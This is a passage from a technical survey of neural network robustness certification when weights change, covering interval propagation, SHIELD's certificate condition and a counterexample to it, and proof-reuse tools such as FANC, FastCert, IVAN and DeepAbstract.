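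Both methods guarantee average accuracy. If the guaranteed minimum is 90% on 1,000 samples, an update may mislabel up to 100 of them. However, interval propagation checks each sample separately, and any sample that passes will keep its correct label after every permitted update.

This still protects only the sample, not the region around it. Interval propagation could cover the region too by letting the inputs and the weights vary together. With a weight in [0.9, 1.1] and an input in [1.7, 2.3], the product lies in [1.53, 2.53]. Neither team reports results for this extension. It could succeed only where interval propagation already proves the current network robust, because the weight intervals include the current weights. It therefore could not prove many properties that DeepPoly can.

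Neither method allows for added neurons, since the box has one interval for each existing weight. InterContiNet's tests with all ten classes used a network that had ten output scores from the start.

In principle, engineers could include a future connection by treating it as an existing connection with weight zero. In the three-class example, a connection of weight w from the new neuron q₂ to the first score changes the old margin to x₉ + 1 + wq₂. Since x₉ is never negative and q₂ lies in [0, 3], any w between −0.2 and 0.2 keeps this margin at 0.4 or more. Training could then choose any w in that range, as long as q₂ stays in [0, 3].

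### Weights generated for each task

In SHIELD, Krukowski and colleagues give each task its own weights. A second network, the hypernetwork, takes a short list of numbers that represents the task and produces all the weights of a classifier for it. Learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, and this changes the classifiers for earlier tasks. A penalty discourages these changes but does not limit how large they can be.

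Krukowski and colleagues give a condition under which an old certificate should survive. Let M be the margin that interval propagation certifies over B(x, ε), which is the correct class's lowest score minus the highest score of any other class. Let Δ be the largest change in any score at the sample x when the weights change. The condition is

Δ ≤ M/2.

The correct score can fall by at most Δ and another score can rise by at most Δ, so the margin at x shrinks by at most 2Δ. But the proof also applies this limit to every other input in the region, which does not follow from the limit at x.

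A network with one input gives a counterexample. Let its scores be 1 − wx and 0, with the sample at x = 0 and ε = 0.3. With w = 0, the first class scores 1 higher everywhere, so M = 1. Suppose retraining changes w to 10. The scores at x = 0 are still 1 and 0, so Δ = 0 and the condition holds. But at x = 0.2 the first score is −1, and the label changes. Measuring the change only at the sample is therefore not enough to guarantee the label in the region around it.

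Krukowski and colleagues found that 97.7% of samples met the condition on Permuted MNIST, 95.6% on Rotated MNIST and 99.0% on Split CIFAR-100. The scores at the samples therefore changed little, but nothing definite follows about the surrounding regions. The certified accuracy they report is better evidence about those regions, because it comes from running interval propagation on the final weights.

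The condition would guarantee robustness if Δ were the largest change anywhere in the region and stayed strictly below M/2. Interval propagation might still fail to prove the new network robust. For example, the uneven split of x₅ described earlier leaves the function unchanged but widens the interval for x₇ from [0, 4] to [−2, 6]. Finding the largest change would require analyzing both networks over the region, so verifying the new network directly would usually be simpler.

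A safer option is to store each classifier's weights once its task is complete. The old certificates would then remain valid, but the system would need a full copy of the weights for every task, which SHIELD is meant to avoid.

If the task is not specified, SHIELD runs the classifiers for all tasks and uses the most confident prediction. A certificate for one classifier does not cover this choice, since a small perturbation could make the wrong classifier more confident. In this setting, accuracy on Permuted MNIST was 97.5% without an attack and 79.8% under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy was 23.1% without an attack and 15.2% under AutoAttack.

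### Reusing earlier proofs

Engineers can also prove the guarantee again for the new weights, reusing parts of the old proof to save time. For example, Fischer and colleagues store boxes, also called templates, at a middle layer, and a query that matches one can skip the remaining layers.

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended proof reuse to modified networks with a tool called FANC. The tests covered quantization, which stores weights less precisely, and pruning, which removes weights. FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than running DeepZ from scratch.

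Proving a template again after the later layers change is worthwhile if many queries can then use it, such as one for each position where an attacker might place a small patch on one image. Pham and Sun's certificates involve only one query per image. The verifier would have to analyse the early layers for that query and the later layers for the template, which together take about as much work as a new proof.

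Templates have limits even when the network stays the same. Das and colleagues model their speed-up for a network with L layers and templates at layer k. If c is the extra work of building and searching the templates, as a fraction of the ordinary work, the speed-up is

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where ρ is the share of queries that fall inside a template. Take seven layers, templates at layer 3 and c = 0.05. If 80% of queries match, verification is about 1.7 times faster. If only 5% match, it is about 2% slower. The formula assumes that every layer takes equally long, so it probably underestimates the gain for DeepPoly, whose later layers take longer.

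Templates must be large to match many queries, but large templates are harder to prove. A neuron that is unstable in a query is also unstable in any template that contains the query. A template that covers many queries with different unstable neurons therefore has many unstable neurons, and its bounds may be too loose for a proof. FastCert, a tool by Das and colleagues, first tries a small sample of queries, then decides whether to use templates and where to place them. It was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier template method.

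*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which stores the tree of cases from the old branch-and-bound proof and reuses it for the new network. The cases cover every input whatever the weights are, so the tree is a valid starting point and the verifier only has to compute new bounds.

In their example, a proof from scratch needs bounds for nine nodes of the tree. Five of these are leaves, where the old proof succeeded, so a new proof that starts at the leaves needs only five bounds. IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the old proof, which reduces the number of bounds to three. If a bound is no longer good enough, the verifier splits that case further.

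IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verification from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu, with a maximum speedup of 43 times. Unlike templates, it can save time even with one query per image. It helps only when the old proof needed splitting, so it doesn't speed up verification of a property that DeepPoly proves in a single pass.

IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, but the same approach should also work when neurons are added. The cases for the old ReLUs would still cover every input, and the verifier could split the new ReLUs as needed. The speedup would probably be smaller if the new neurons caused much of the imprecision.

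*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) transfers proofs between networks of different sizes. It merges neurons that produce similar outputs on a set of sample inputs, keeping one neuron from each group and giving it the sum of the group's outgoing weights. It then runs DeepPoly on the smaller network and transfers the proof to the original if the neurons in each group are similar enough.

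This merging reverses the neuron splitting in Net2Net, so it might help with a network that engineers have enlarged by copying neurons and then trained lightly. But as with SHIELD, a proof needs a bound on the difference between the two networks that holds throughout the perturbation region, because similarity on sample inputs is not enough.
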